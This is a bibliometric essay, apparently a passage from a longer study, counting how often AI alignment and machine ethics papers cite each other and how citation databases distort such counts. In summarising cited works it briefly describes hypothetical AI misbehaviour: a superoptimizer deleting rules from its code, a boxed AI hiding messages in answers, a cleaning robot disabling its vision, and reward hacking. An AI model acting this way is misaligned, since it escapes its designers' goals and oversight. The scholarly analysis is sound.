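Kirchner and colleagues' own study illustrates the last problem. *Alignment Pretraining* cites it as "Researching alignment research". A shortened version on the forum is titled *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*. The volunteers at StampyAI, who now maintain the dataset, recommend a citation with the original title but the wrong preprint number. A matching program could easily treat these as different works.

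These losses compound. Suppose alignment authors have cited machine ethics 100 times, 40 of them in Forum posts. A database that leaves out the Forum misses those 40, leaving 60. If a quarter of the 60 cite chapters and symposium papers that have no records, 45 remain. If the database then fails to match one in five of those to the cited work, it shows 36.

Using percentages instead of totals corrects for missing citations only if the database loses all kinds of citations at the same rate. It may lose citations to forum posts more often than others. When a machine ethics paper cites an alignment forum post, a database that keeps unmatched references counts the citation in the paper's total but doesn't link it to alignment work, so the paper appears to cite alignment less than it does. A database that discards unmatched references makes the reference list look shorter.

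### Choosing a database

The choice of database can change the number of papers found more than tenfold. Tolmeijer et al. ran one query for implementations of machine ethics and got 18 results from Web of Science, 237 from Scopus and 247 from SpringerLink, a publisher's own site. AAAI's publication site, where one might expect early work in the field, returned four. Part of the difference probably depends on whether a site searches the full text or only titles and abstracts. Tolmeijer et al. found 37 usable items through their database searches, then reached a final set of 49 by following up related work and other papers by the same first authors.

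The most useful comparison of reference coverage is *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (Culbert, Hobert and colleagues, 2024). OpenAlex is a free database that opened in 2022; the other two charge for access. The study covered 16.8 million papers from 2015 to 2022 that all three contained. On average, OpenAlex linked 34.9 references per paper to other records, against 33.4 for each of the others. But Web of Science and Scopus also kept references they could not link, bringing their totals to about 43 per paper, whereas OpenAlex keeps only references to works it indexes.

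Every paper in this test had a unique digital identifier and appeared in all three databases. The result is therefore reassuring for articles in journals such as *Minds and Machines*, but it is weak evidence about alignment preprints or papers from small symposia. OpenAlex as a whole averaged only 7.6 linked references per record, compared with 16.9 for Web of Science and 18.7 for Scopus.

Google Scholar was not part of the new comparison, but Culbert and colleagues cite earlier studies that found it had the widest citation coverage. Juric and colleagues valued its preprints but found its quality uneven and its tools for exploring results limited.

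| Database | Advantage for this task | Main loss or error | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | Keeps references it cannot link | Finds few machine ethics papers | A small sample; references to unidentified works |
| Scopus | Keeps references it cannot link; finds more machine ethics | Misses forum posts; many duplicate identifiers | Little alignment theory; citations split between records |
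| Google Scholar | Widest citation coverage, preprints included | Records of uneven quality | Counts that are too high until someone removes duplicates |
| OpenAlex | Free, very large and open to checking | Discards references to works it does not index | Short reference lists and missing cross-citations |

Coverage also varies by subject. An older study that Culbert and colleagues cite found that the predecessor of Web of Science covered about 90% of the references in molecular biology but far fewer in the arts and humanities, which is a problem for a field that draws on moral philosophy. In the KTH class that includes work on artificial moral agents, reference coverage is only 20%.

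Culbert and colleagues' figures date from 2023, and OpenAlex has since added at least 151 million references, so anyone using it should check the current version. They also found author records with more than 10,000 publications, apparently because OpenAlex had merged different people with similar names. In a co-authorship map, such a record could connect two groups that have never worked together.

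Leaving out everything that is hard to index avoids some of these errors but creates another. Roytburg and Miller sampled twelve conferences and no preprints, partly because they would have had to find relevant preprints by following links between papers, which would have built the pattern they were studying into their sample. That reason is sound, but leaving out preprints excludes much of the alignment literature.

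The safest way to count cross-citations is from the papers themselves, treating links in forum posts as references. If that is too much work, a hand count of a small sample can be used to estimate how many the database misses. If readers find 20 cross-citations in 50 papers and the database has 12 of them, it has caught 60%. The sample should include forum posts and book chapters, because most of the missed citations are there.

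## How often alignment papers cite machine ethics

In a hand count of five alignment documents, machine ethics made up between 5% and 27% of the references. The earliest alignment authors knew machine ethics and gave reasons for departing from it. An influential 2016 paper on technical safety problems leaves the field out of its survey of neighbouring fields. Papers about which values a machine should have are more likely to discuss machine ethics at length.

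### Five reference lists

We made this count ourselves, using five documents published between 2009 and 2025. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, asked which assumptions of machine ethics would fail for a machine far more intelligent than people. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, considered what would happen if such a machine followed existing proposals. Yampolskiy (2013) argued against machine ethics in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach*. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out the research agenda behind an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. The fifth document is the 2025 review of value alignment by McKinlay and colleagues.

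These five papers are not a random sample. The first three have "machine ethics" in their titles, so they were bound to cite the field. None of the five is an ordinary technical paper, and none is from 2026, so their average is weak evidence of how often alignment research as a whole cites machine ethics.

One coder applied the counting rule to every cited work, as was done for Vishwanath and Slavkovik's paper. The figures in brackets also include doubtful cases, such as articles on robot ethics in general or on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

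| Document | References | Machine ethics items | Share | Items of both kinds | Main use of the machine ethics items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and colleagues | 19 | 4 (6) | 21% | 1 | Contrast |
| Muehlhauser and Helm | 186 | 18 (20) | 10% | 4 | Mostly rejection, some support |
| Yampolskiy | 49 | 13 (18) | 27% | 0 | Background, then rejection |
| Russell and colleagues | 88 | 4 (5) | 5% | 0 | Background, one borrowing |
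| McKinlay and colleagues | 143 | 26 (31) | 18% | 4 | Borrowing, as material for the review |

The shares depend partly on how people write reference lists. Ten of Yampolskiy's 49 references are works he wrote or co-wrote on identifying avatars and software agents, and he cites all ten in one sentence. Without them, machine ethics would make up 33% of his references. Two of Muehlhauser and Helm's 18 items are edited collections, and they also list individual papers from those collections.

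Russell and colleagues list 85 numbered references and mention three more works only by author and year. One of these is Wallach and Allen's *Moral machines*, so a program that read only the numbered references would miss one of the four machine ethics works they cite.

Wallach and Allen are the only machine ethicists whom all five documents cite. Three cite the Andersons. The citations to Wallach slightly weaken his complaint, although he could be cited by a few well-read authors and still be unknown to most of the field.

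### Why the early authors departed

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton wrote as visiting fellows of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of very advanced AI. Their paper is only a few pages long, but it introduces machine ethics fairly. It describes the disagreement over whether a machine should be able to make and justify explicit moral judgements, and lists proposals ranging from Guarini's neural network to Kant's categorical imperative.

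Their objection rests on a distinction that they took from the writer Gary Drescher. A situation-action machine has rules that tell it what to do in response to particular stimuli. Its goals are only implicit in those rules, so it copes badly with anything new. A choice machine has explicit goals, in the form of a utility function over outcomes, and picks whichever action has the highest expected utility. Shulman and colleagues think much of machine ethics concerns machines nearer the first type, which are acceptable only while certain facts about their situation hold. They list four such assumptions and explain how each could fail:

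- **People design the machines, which cannot alter their own architecture.** A superintelligent machine might be able to rewrite its goals, so it would need goals that it did not want to change.
- **People are more powerful than the machines and can give them reasons to cooperate.** A machine that could impose its preferences by force would have to want the same outcomes as humanity for their own sake.
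- **Designers can test the machines in conditions much like those of actual use.** As a machine's knowledge and abilities grow, motives that once produced good behaviour may produce catastrophic behaviour.
- **Design proceeds in small steps, with plenty of human supervision.** If machines began designing better machines, intelligence might rise too quickly for anyone to step in.

The paper cites a roboethics roadmap for the first assumption and a 2008 paper by Wallach, Allen and Smit for the third and fourth. It mostly cites Yudkowsky for the corresponding dangers. It gives no source for the second assumption, so it offers little evidence that machine ethicists relied on that assumption.

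Shulman and colleagues ended by urging machine ethicists to investigate decision procedures for very powerful machines; they did not want to replace the field. Their companion paper, *Which consequentialism?* (2009), develops Wallach, Allen and Smit's earlier challenge that consequentialist theories differ a great deal. It concludes that machine ethics must draw on moral psychology to succeed fully. So in 2009, at least some people worried about superintelligence were writing for machine ethicists.

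Muehlhauser and Helm, also at MIRI, were more critical in their chapter for a book co-edited by the machine ethicist James Moor. They wrote of a "machine superoptimizer", which is simply very good at achieving its goals, rather than a "superintelligence", because people associate intelligence with good qualities such as honesty.

"Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) asks readers to imagine an enormously powerful genie that will enforce any consistent set of moral principles throughout the universe, taking them completely literally. If told to maximise pleasure, the genie might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat a single pleasant experience. If told to minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. If told to satisfy human desires, its easiest method may be to rewire people to want only to lie on the ground.

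Muehlhauser and Helm then examined the field's two categories. Top-down systems with rules, such as Thomas Powers's proposal for a Kantian machine, have a familiar problem in that rules can conflict or fail to cover a case. A superoptimizer adds a worse problem because it would treat any rule outside its goals as an obstacle, and could delete the rule from its code or build another machine without it. Putting the rule inside the goals does not help much, since somebody must still define a word like "harm" precisely.

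They cite four proposals for learning moral principles from cases, including Guarini's, as examples of the bottom-up approach. They worry that a machine may learn the wrong principle because of a coincidence in the examples, and illustrate this with a story about an army network meant to detect tanks in a forest. The photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network learned to recognise shadows instead.

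This is a serious objection to using such methods on a superoptimizer, but none of the four proposals set out to build one. It also applies to much of the later alignment work. The model that OpenAI trained to predict its labellers' preferences learned from examples too, and could have picked up coincidental patterns. Muehlhauser and Helm say they have no space in the chapter to test many moral theories, including the system of competing duties that the Andersons and Armen had programmed, and invite readers to try these on the superoptimizer.

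Some of Muehlhauser and Helm's citations are favorable. They quote the Andersons' warning that a machine's program cannot contain vagueness, and they take encouragement from Moor's remark that "More powerful machines need more powerful machine ethics." They suggest building in the values that people would have if they knew more and had the desires they wished to have. Yudkowsky had proposed a version of this, but Muehlhauser and Helm present it as an approach to developing "a machine ethics". This supports part of Wallach's renaming claim, since two authors working on what later became alignment used his field's name for it. It also counts against the idea that the early researchers were ignorant of his field.

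Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is the only one of the three who also rejects the name. He complained that most papers on machine ethics were purely philosophical and did little more than repeat that it was needed and argue over which moral code to install. He wrote that no code could satisfy all of humanity, because ethical norms are not universal. He also argued that a machine could pass a "Moral Turing Test" by behaving as morally as a person and still not be good enough, because people sometimes behave immorally. He wanted machines that were safe and law-abiding by design, and ideally able to prove that they would remain safe after redesigning themselves.

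Until then, he would keep a superintelligent machine sealed off and ask it only questions that people could answer themselves. His example is a scientist with two equally promising cancer cures, each needing three years to test. Asking the machine which to try first could save three years, and the answer is too short to hide a message in.

The charge that the field was purely philosophical was too sweeping, because the 2005 symposium had included a utilitarian robot and Guarini had trained a neural network. The argument from moral disagreement is better, but it also counts against Yampolskiy's own proposal, since countries disagree about the law too.

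The text of Yampolskiy's paper is milder than its subtitle. He asks for philosophical discussion to be "supplemented" by safety engineering, and he expects the experts who approve questions for a sealed machine to know the latest work in machine ethics. Of his 13 citations, 11 appear in the opening paragraph, mainly to show how many names and moral codes people had proposed, so it would be a mistake to classify them all as rejections from the title alone.

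*Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) begins with a very similar list of names and references, so counting both papers would count one block of citations almost twice. The early authors also read one another. Muehlhauser and Helm cite both papers by Shulman and colleagues and thank Joshua Fox, Yampolskiy's later co-author, for comments. In an interview that MIRI published, Muehlhauser asked Yampolskiy about his case against machine ethics. The three early reference lists are therefore better evidence about one small circle than about a generation of alignment researchers.

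### Two research agendas

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark first published their agenda in *AI Magazine* in 2015. They had drafted it with help from people at that year's Puerto Rico conference, where Wallach had found little awareness of machine ethics. Yet the agenda has a heading for machine ethics among its short-term priorities, and it cites *Moral machines*. The three clearly knew of the field by the time they published, though they may have learned of it from Wallach or Moor at the conference.

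The short paragraph under the heading has no citations. It consists of three questions: how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against the near-certainty of expensive damage, how experts should involve the public in such decisions, and whether there should be national standards.

The four machine ethics items come later, in the part on computer science. Russell and colleagues cite Wallach and Allen for the point that if a moral theory takes too long to apply in an emergency, the machine may need a faster approximation. They cite two more works for the idea that computer models of ethical reasoning could show which methods are practical. The fourth item, "Towards an Ethical Robot" by Alan Winfield and others, appears in a passage on verification, which means proving that a system meets its specification. It counts as a cross-citation under the rule, but Russell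 and colleagues do not use it for anything to do with ethics.

The paper discusses value alignment under its long-term priorities and contrasts it with machine ethics. It argues that it may not be practical to spell out human preferences "in the style of near-future machine ethics" for powerful agents that act in many areas of life. Even putting an entire body of law into a utility function, it says, is far beyond anyone's ability, and the result would be unsatisfactory because laws rely on people to interpret them. The paper suggests systems that acquire values while running, for instance by inferring a person's preferences from behaviour. It also suggests a method "explicitly inspired by the way humans acquire ethical values".

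The paper cites no machine ethics work for that last option, although that option closely resembles the bottom-up approach. The contrast also treats machine ethics as explicit specification, which leaves out Guarini and everyone else who had tried to make machines learn morality from examples. The paper cites the field's best-known book but passes over the work nearest to its own proposal, which is better evidence for Wallach's complaint than the total of four.

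A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out a more technical agenda. It defines an accident as harm that results when a designer has an objective in mind and the system does something else. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, switch off its own vision so that it cannot see any mess, or try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. None of these problems requires a moral theory, because everyone agrees on what the robot should have done.

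The section on related efforts in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, covers researchers who verify physical systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, "futurist" groups including MIRI, and earlier calls for safety research. It then lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy, but not machine ethics. The closest match is a 1990s paper in which Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked researchers to formalise Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) reports that Amodei and colleagues surveyed 170 papers, so counting this doubtful case would raise machine ethics' share by only 0.6 percentage points.

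Simple ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the omission. Amodei and colleagues cite the agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, which has a heading on machine ethics, and they thank Dewey for helpful discussions. They therefore had a pointer to the field, whether or not they followed it up. Their definition of an accident suggests why they may not have needed to draw on machine ethics.

The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" raises one question with some moral content, because it should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone that may belong to someone. The paper treats this as a problem of limited feedback, since the robot cannot keep asking people whether they have lost anything. A machine ethicist might see a question about respecting property. But the robot could be trained to handle phones correctly without anyone settling why property matters, so citing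 machine ethics would have been useful but not essential.

### Papers about which values to use

Citation patterns differ when the subject is which values a machine should have. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) list "machine ethics" as a keyword and develop their position by arguing against earlier work in the field. They start from the agenda's two options, inferring preferences from behaviour and imitating how people acquire ethical values. They consider these different goals because "values" can mean either what people want or what is right.

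Observation alone can teach only what people want. Concluding that something is right because people do it derives an "ought" from an "is", which they call the naturalistic fallacy. Their example of the practical danger is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began repeating racist and misogynistic remarks.

Kim and colleagues apply the same test to machine ethics. Allen, Smit and Wallach's hybrid approach might include learning through simulated evolution, and Kim and colleagues reply that a norm is not valid merely because it evolved. They add that the hybrid approach is about how to teach a machine ethics, while they are asking what justifies the ethics it learns. The Andersons built a system that derived principles from the judgements of professional ethicists. Kim and colleagues consider this one of the better attempts to avoid the fallacy, but object that ethicists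 disagree and that their intuitions are much like other people's. They also argue that if there is an independent way to check whether the ethicists are right, a designer might as well start from that.

Their alternative is to state ethical principles in formal logic and use observation only to find out whether the conditions in those principles hold. This proposal developed from a dispute with machine ethicists, so the argument would be incomplete without those citations. The agenda by Russell and colleagues also cites Winfield's robot, but any other work on verifying robots could replace it. A simple count weights both kinds of citation equally.

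McKinlay and colleagues rely on machine ethics even more heavily. They sorted excerpts from the papers they reviewed into six themes and named the three papers that supplied the most excerpts for each. Machine ethics papers fill six of these 18 places. Jakob Stenseke's article on artificial virtuous agents accounts for three, and "Artificial Morality" is first under the theme of how people and machines reason about values. Of the 26 machine ethics items in the review, 23 date from 2015 or later.

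The number of citations therefore seems to depend on the kind of alignment paper, at least in these documents. McKinlay and colleagues offer some support from a larger sample. Most of the research they found dealt with the technical problem of getting a system to follow given values. Work on choosing the values, in which they include Gabriel's 2020 article, was rarer and mostly conceptual. If machine ethics citations are concentrated in that smaller group, a survey of mostly technical papers will find few of them, even if every paper on choosing values cites machine ethics.

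These papers may cite differently because of their writers' training as much as their subject, however. Amodei and most of his co-authors worked at AI companies, whereas Kim, Donaldson and Hooker worked at universities, and Donaldson is a business ethicist. Separating the two effects would require counting citations in technical papers by philosophers and in papers on values by machine learning researchers.

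### Why surveys overstate contact

Surveys tend to cite more widely than ordinary papers because they aim to cover a field and its neighbours. The survey *AI Alignment* lists the Andersons' 2005 symposium paper, their 2007 report on the symposium, and their 2011 collection. These citations show that its authors knew of machine ethics, but they are not evidence that the hundreds of technical papers in the survey cite the Andersons.

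A review's search method can raise the figure further. McKinlay and colleagues first searched for phrases such as "value alignment" and "human preference", and kept 90 papers after reading the full text. They then found that virtue ethics and the social contract were relevant, so they ran a second search that combined either phrase with terms for AI. This search did not require any mention of alignment and added 31 papers.

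Eight of the 26 machine ethics items have "virtue" or "virtuous" in their titles. Leaving them out would lower the share from 18% to 13%. Some of the eight might have turned up without the second search, but that search was almost certain to find machine ethics, since people who write about virtue and artificial agents often ask whether a machine could be virtuous.

McKinlay and colleagues used Scopus, which they say omits most workshops and many computer science conferences. Much technical alignment work appears in those venues, so the review probably gives too much weight to journal articles by philosophers.

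About a quarter of the papers in the review's first round cited Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*. The review says that papers also cited the ideas in *Moral machines* "frequently", but gives no number. A comparable percentage for Wallach and Allen, who wrote *Moral machines*, would be more useful here than the review's own reference list, because it would show how many alignment papers had any contact with machine ethics.

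Combining reference lists can hide this difference. The five documents in the table have 485 references in total, of which 65, or 13%, are machine ethics items. Adding one document with 170 references and no machine ethics would reduce the share to 10%. A combined share can also make citation look more widespread than it is. Suppose a survey has 400 references, 20 of them to machine ethics, and ten technical papers have 40 references each and cite none. The combined share is 2.5%, which could suggest that most of the documents cite a little machine ethics, when ten of the 11 cite none. A larger count should therefore keep surveys separate and report the proportion of papers that cite machine ethics at least once.

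## How often machine ethics papers cite alignment

Works on alignment made up 2% to 9% of the references in three machine ethics documents from 2020 to 2025. The earliest cites only philosophical and general works on alignment. The two later ones also cite technical research, mostly on reinforcement learning and none on training language models. Machine ethicists also overlook much of one another's work, which makes a missing alignment citation harder to interpret.

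### Three more reference lists

One coder made this count using the same rule as before. Two of the documents are surveys. Tolmeijer et al. cover 49 papers describing machines with some ethical theory built in, and *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* covers attempts to make reinforcement learning agents behave ethically.

The other document is a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025). Dargasz built a simulated robot that carries a package across a narrow bridge. On the way, the robot might knock people into the water or come across people who are drowning. It learns which facts are reasons for acting. For example, a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue. The robot can also learn which reason takes priority when two conflict.

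| Document | References | Alignment items | Share | Items of both kinds | Main use of the alignment items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolmeijer et al. | 155 | 3 (3) | 2% | 2 | Background |
| *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* | 77 | 7 (11) | 9% | 7 | Material for the review |
| Dargasz | 114 | 9 (15) | 8% | 1 | Partly to define safety and alignment |

The figures in brackets include doubtful cases. Several of these are papers on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what someone is trying to achieve by watching them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell wrote one in 2000, about fifteen years before Russell began to talk about value alignment. The technique later became central to his alignment proposal, but the early papers are about learning to perform tasks.

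These shares are mostly lower than the 5% to 27% found for alignment documents citing machine ethics. The comparison is unfair, however, because three of the five alignment documents have "machine ethics" in their titles, while none of the three machine ethics papers has "alignment" in its title. The newest of these papers dates from April 2025, so the count misses any later changes.

### What the citations are for

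Tolmeijer et al. make little use of the three alignment works they cite. They cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when summarising someone else's warning that giving machines values directly can be dangerous. They cite Yudkowsky's 2001 work only to explain why they left "friendly AI" out of their search. They list Gabriel's 2020 article as an example of machine ethics, among "theoretical essays on what a machine can or should do". They submitted the survey in May 2019 and Gabriel's preprint appeared in January 2020, so they must have added that citation while revising.

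The two items of both kinds matter more to the survey. Armstrong's 2015 paper proposes a way for a machine to take on new values without interference from its existing ones. Tolmeijer et al. include it among their 49 papers and classify it as consequentialist. The survey also takes three problems from a 2020 article on social choice by Seth Baum (not the Baum of *Disentangling AI Alignment*). These problems arise when a machine follows the public's moral views: whose values to include, how to measure them and how to combine them. A count that left out items of both kinds would miss this borrowing.

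The share is higher in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* largely because of how the reviewers searched. Their query combined "reinforcement learning" with eight other terms. Seven, including "machine ethics", "artificial morality" and "roboethics", are the terms Tolmeijer et al. used. The eighth was "value alignment". The reviewers explained that people had used all these terms interchangeably for embedding ethical theories in machines.

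Six of the seven alignment items are papers that the search turned up for review. The seventh, which Russell co-wrote, introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and the reviewers cite it when explaining different learning methods. Leaving out the six would cut the share from 9% to about 1%, although some of them might have turned up through the other search terms. The reviewers classify the six as machine ethics papers, and under that classification citing them is not cross-citation.

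The reviewers found it difficult in many cases to see the test problems as being about ethics in particular, rather than safety or learning preferences. In one paper, a robot chef learned to cook meals that its owner would like. In another, an agent learned to play Tetris while respecting people's preferences about where the colours should go. An alignment researcher could accept both as tests of whether a machine does what someone wants, but a machine ethicist would question whether the Tetris task involves morality.

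The same review describes machine ethics as not very precisely positioned relative to alignment, which is partly why no survey of the field can be exhaustive. This description is odd given that the review's search treated "value alignment" as a synonym for machine ethics. But it fits the search results, since some of the papers fit the field much better than others.

Dargasz goes further, arguing that researchers should not develop artificial moral agents in isolation from AI safety and alignment, though she distinguishes the three. If her robot can reach a drowning person only by risking knocking someone else off the bridge, morality may require it to go ahead, but few people would call that safe. She regards building a moral agent as an alignment problem if alignment means matching human moral values. But alignment can also mean following a user's intentions or prevailing social norms,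 and a robot that considers only moral reasons would not be aligned in these wider senses.

This view is close to the one in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, which treats machine ethics as one part of alignment. Its author, Kevin Baum, was one of Dargasz's two advisers, so the two works should not count as independent signs that machine ethicists are moving towards alignment.

### Philosophical works and technical results

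A machine ethicist who has not read any research on how to align a system may still cite *Superintelligence* to show that people worry about AI. Separating philosophical and general works from technical ones therefore shows more clearly what each document takes from alignment.

| Document | Philosophical or general works | Technical works |
|---|---|---|
| Tolmeijer et al. | 3: Bostrom's book, Gabriel's article, Yudkowsky on friendly AI | 0 |
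| *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* | 2: one on human reward, one on how theories guide action | 5: avoiding side effects, learning what a person wants (2), measuring reward alignment, balancing several objectives |
| Dargasz | 5: three by Gabriel or with him as co-author, one on social choice, one review of alignment | 4: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, learning from human feedback, reward hacking (2) |

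Only Tolmeijer et al. cite Bostrom's popular book, and none of the three papers cites Russell's *Human Compatible* or research on systems that learn a wrong goal in training. Vishwanath and Slavkovik do cite that research.

The absence of technical alignment work from the 2020 survey is understandable. Tolmeijer et al. found that logical reasoning was the most common technique in their sample and that only about 10% of the papers relied purely on learning. Reward hacking, one of the problems that alignment research studies, doesn't arise in a machine that applies handwritten rules.

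That excuse is weaker for recent work. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, 22 papers try to make an agent behave ethically by changing its reward function, far more than change any other component. A popular method gives the agent separate rewards for its task and for ethical behaviour, then combines them:

total reward = task reward + *w* × ethical reward

The weight *w* controls how much ethics counts. Suppose a robot earns ten points for delivering a package and one ethical point for a rescue, and has time for only one. It will choose the rescue only if *w* is greater than ten. Dargasz describes an algorithm by Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors that finds the smallest weight at which every strategy that is best overall is also best by the ethical reward alone.

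This guarantee is useful, but it covers only the ethical reward as written. If the designer rewarded rescues but forgot to penalise pushing people into the river, the best strategy might be to push people in and then rescue them, and the algorithm would ensure that the robot did so. Alignment researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking and have studied it, so their results are directly relevant to the method.

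Dargasz has a different objection to reward-based methods. She thinks they commit the designer to consequentialism, the view that only an action's results make it right or wrong, and hide the answer to any moral conflict in the reward numbers. Her own robot learns from a "moral judge" that corrects it when it has missed a reason or ranked two reasons wrongly. If the robot ignores a drowning person, for example, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds this to its reasons. In her prototype, the judge is a rule-based program.

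The alignment method closest to her proposal is probably learning from human feedback, and she cites the 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others that applied it to deep reinforcement learning. The agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, by contrast, did not cite its closest counterparts in machine ethics.

An alignment citation would also have been useful in an earlier survey, Nallur's *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020). The survey describes a robot that Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield programmed to follow Asimov's laws. Every few seconds, software called the consequence engine predicts the outcome of the robot's planned action. Any outcome that breaks a law gets a negative score, with the largest penalty for harm to a human, and the engine interrupts the plan if necessary. Nallur warns that this makes the robot's ethics "extremely fragile", because even a typing error in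 the scores could reverse its priorities.

Nallur cites nobody for this warning, although *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had dealt with badly specified objectives four years earlier. Its examples mostly concern objectives that are wrong even though the code works as written, so it would not have replaced his point about typing errors. But it would have shown his readers that correcting them is not enough.

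### After language models

Alignment became far better known as chatbots spread after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This might seem to explain why alignment's share rose from 2% in the 2020 survey to 9% and 8% in the later documents.

The works cited suggest another explanation. None of the nine technical items in the later documents is about training a language model, and none of the three lists includes the 2022 paper on GPT-3 by Ouyang and colleagues. The nearest technical works are two items of both kinds in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*: MACHIAVELLI and a paper on teaching social norms to agents. Both use text-based games. Most of the rest deals with agents that learn from rewards. Dargasz cites a 2024 paper on how social choice theory could help combine conflicting human feedback, but that paper is about whose values to use.

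Meanwhile, machine ethicists had started using reinforcement learning themselves. The number of papers in the 2024 review rose steadily from 2020 and peaked in 2023, the last year the review covers. People who train agents with rewards have a practical reason to read about side effects and reward hacking, even if they don't work with language models. Both later documents are about reinforcement learning, so the count can't separate this effect from the influence of language models. Recent machine ethics papers that use logic would be a better test. If they also cite more alignment work than earlier logic-based papers did, the growing fame of alignment would be the more likely cause.

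In their survey *Computational Machine Ethics*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) define their subject as a subfield of AI ethics that implements moral behaviour in machines. They say that the survey *AI Alignment* overlaps with some of the work in their field but has "less of a focus on ethics". *AI Alignment* in turn cites the Andersons' work on machine ethics.

Zhong and colleagues also classify as machine ethics some work that its creators presented as alignment. They list *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* twice, under systems based on virtues and under data collected from the general public. Counting only pure alignment items may therefore understate how much work on language models newer machine ethics surveys contain.

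### Weak contact inside machine ethics

Machine ethics is divided between philosophers, who ask what a machine ought to do or whether it could be a moral agent, and computer scientists, who want to find out what they can build. A philosopher may argue that a moral agent has to be conscious, which gives a programmer nothing to implement. A programmer may turn a moral problem into a score to maximise, and a philosopher may reply that the score leaves out most of what made the problem a moral one.

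Tolmeijer et al., whose team included philosophers and computer scientists, warn that philosophers working alone can produce theories too abstract to implement, and that computer scientists working alone may misunderstand the theory they implement. They also avoid the term "artificial moral agent" because researchers disagree so much about what an agent is.

Tolmeijer et al. see signs that the computer scientists are divided too, into clusters that work on norms for groups of agents, on translating ethical theories into logic, and on machine learning. They borrow the sociologist Richard Whitley's term "polycentric oligarchy" for a field of separate clusters whose members confirm one another's assumptions and seldom talk to outsiders. This was their impression "at first glance", and they did not measure citations.

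The 2024 review found a similar problem within machine learning. Few teams tested their agents on the same problems, and most compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics rather than with another team's ethical agent. For instance, only two of the reviewed papers used vegan Pac-Man, a game in which the agent is supposed to avoid eating the ghosts.

As a rough check, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* cites five of the 49 papers that Tolmeijer et al. surveyed, and Dargasz cites two. These figures somewhat understate how much the two works draw on earlier machine ethics research, because Tolmeijer et al. kept only one paper when a research group had described similar systems in several, and later writers may cite the others. For example, the 2024 review cites three further works by the Andersons. Many of the 49 papers also use logic, so they may be of little use to someone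 training an agent with rewards.

Neither explanation accounts for why *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* doesn't cite a 2016 paper by David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman. "Reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical decision making" tested a learning agent on two moral dilemmas. The agent was one of only two systems in the 2020 survey that used reinforcement learning alone, and Nallur also describes it. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* cites both surveys. It also cites Armstrong's paper on loading values as an early example of work on its subject, which belongs as much to alignment as to machine ethics.

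The reviewers more likely missed Abel's paper in their search than judged it irrelevant, since its title describes the subject of their review. Abel and his co-authors presented the paper at an AAAI workshop, and the reviewers did not search AAAI's publication site, which Tolmeijer et al. had searched. Two of the three reviewers, Vishwanath and Slavkovik, cited the paper the following year.

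## Judging whether a citation count is low

Work on machine ethics makes up 5% of the references in the research agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. Judging whether that share is low requires a comparison, because it could be small for a closely related field or large for a field that has published little.

Researchers who study citations statistically have the same difficulty with single papers. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) gives the example of a 2005 paper with 25 citations and a 2010 paper with ten. If papers in that field average 40 citations for 2005 and five for 2010, the newer paper has done better. The main distortion between fields is size, because a large field has more papers to cite. *Quantifying the higher-order influence of scientific publications* (2020) found a correlation above 0.9 between citation flows among disciplines and the disciplines'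 size.

### Observed and expected citations

The simplest correction is to work out how many citations a literature would get if authors picked their references at random from everything they could have cited, which is called the pool. The result is the expected cross-citation, and dividing the observed figure by it gives a ratio:

ratio = share of references going to the other literature ÷ that literature's share of the pool

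A ratio of 1 means that authors cite the other literature in proportion to its size. *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* (Baccini and Petrovich, 2023) describes a measure of the same form, the "over-citation ratio", which shows whether a country cites its own papers more than its share of world output would predict.

All the numbers in this example are invented:

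| | Alignment citing machine ethics | Machine ethics citing alignment |
|---|---|---|
| References examined | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| References to the other literature | 20 | 120 |
| Observed share | 0.2% | 3% |
| Other literature's share of the pool | 0.5% | 5% |
| Expected references | 50 | 200 |
| Ratio | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each group cites the other less than expected from the other's size. Most of the fifteenfold difference in the raw shares comes from the small size of machine ethics, which makes alignment researchers look far more neglectful than machine ethicists. The ratios differ much less.

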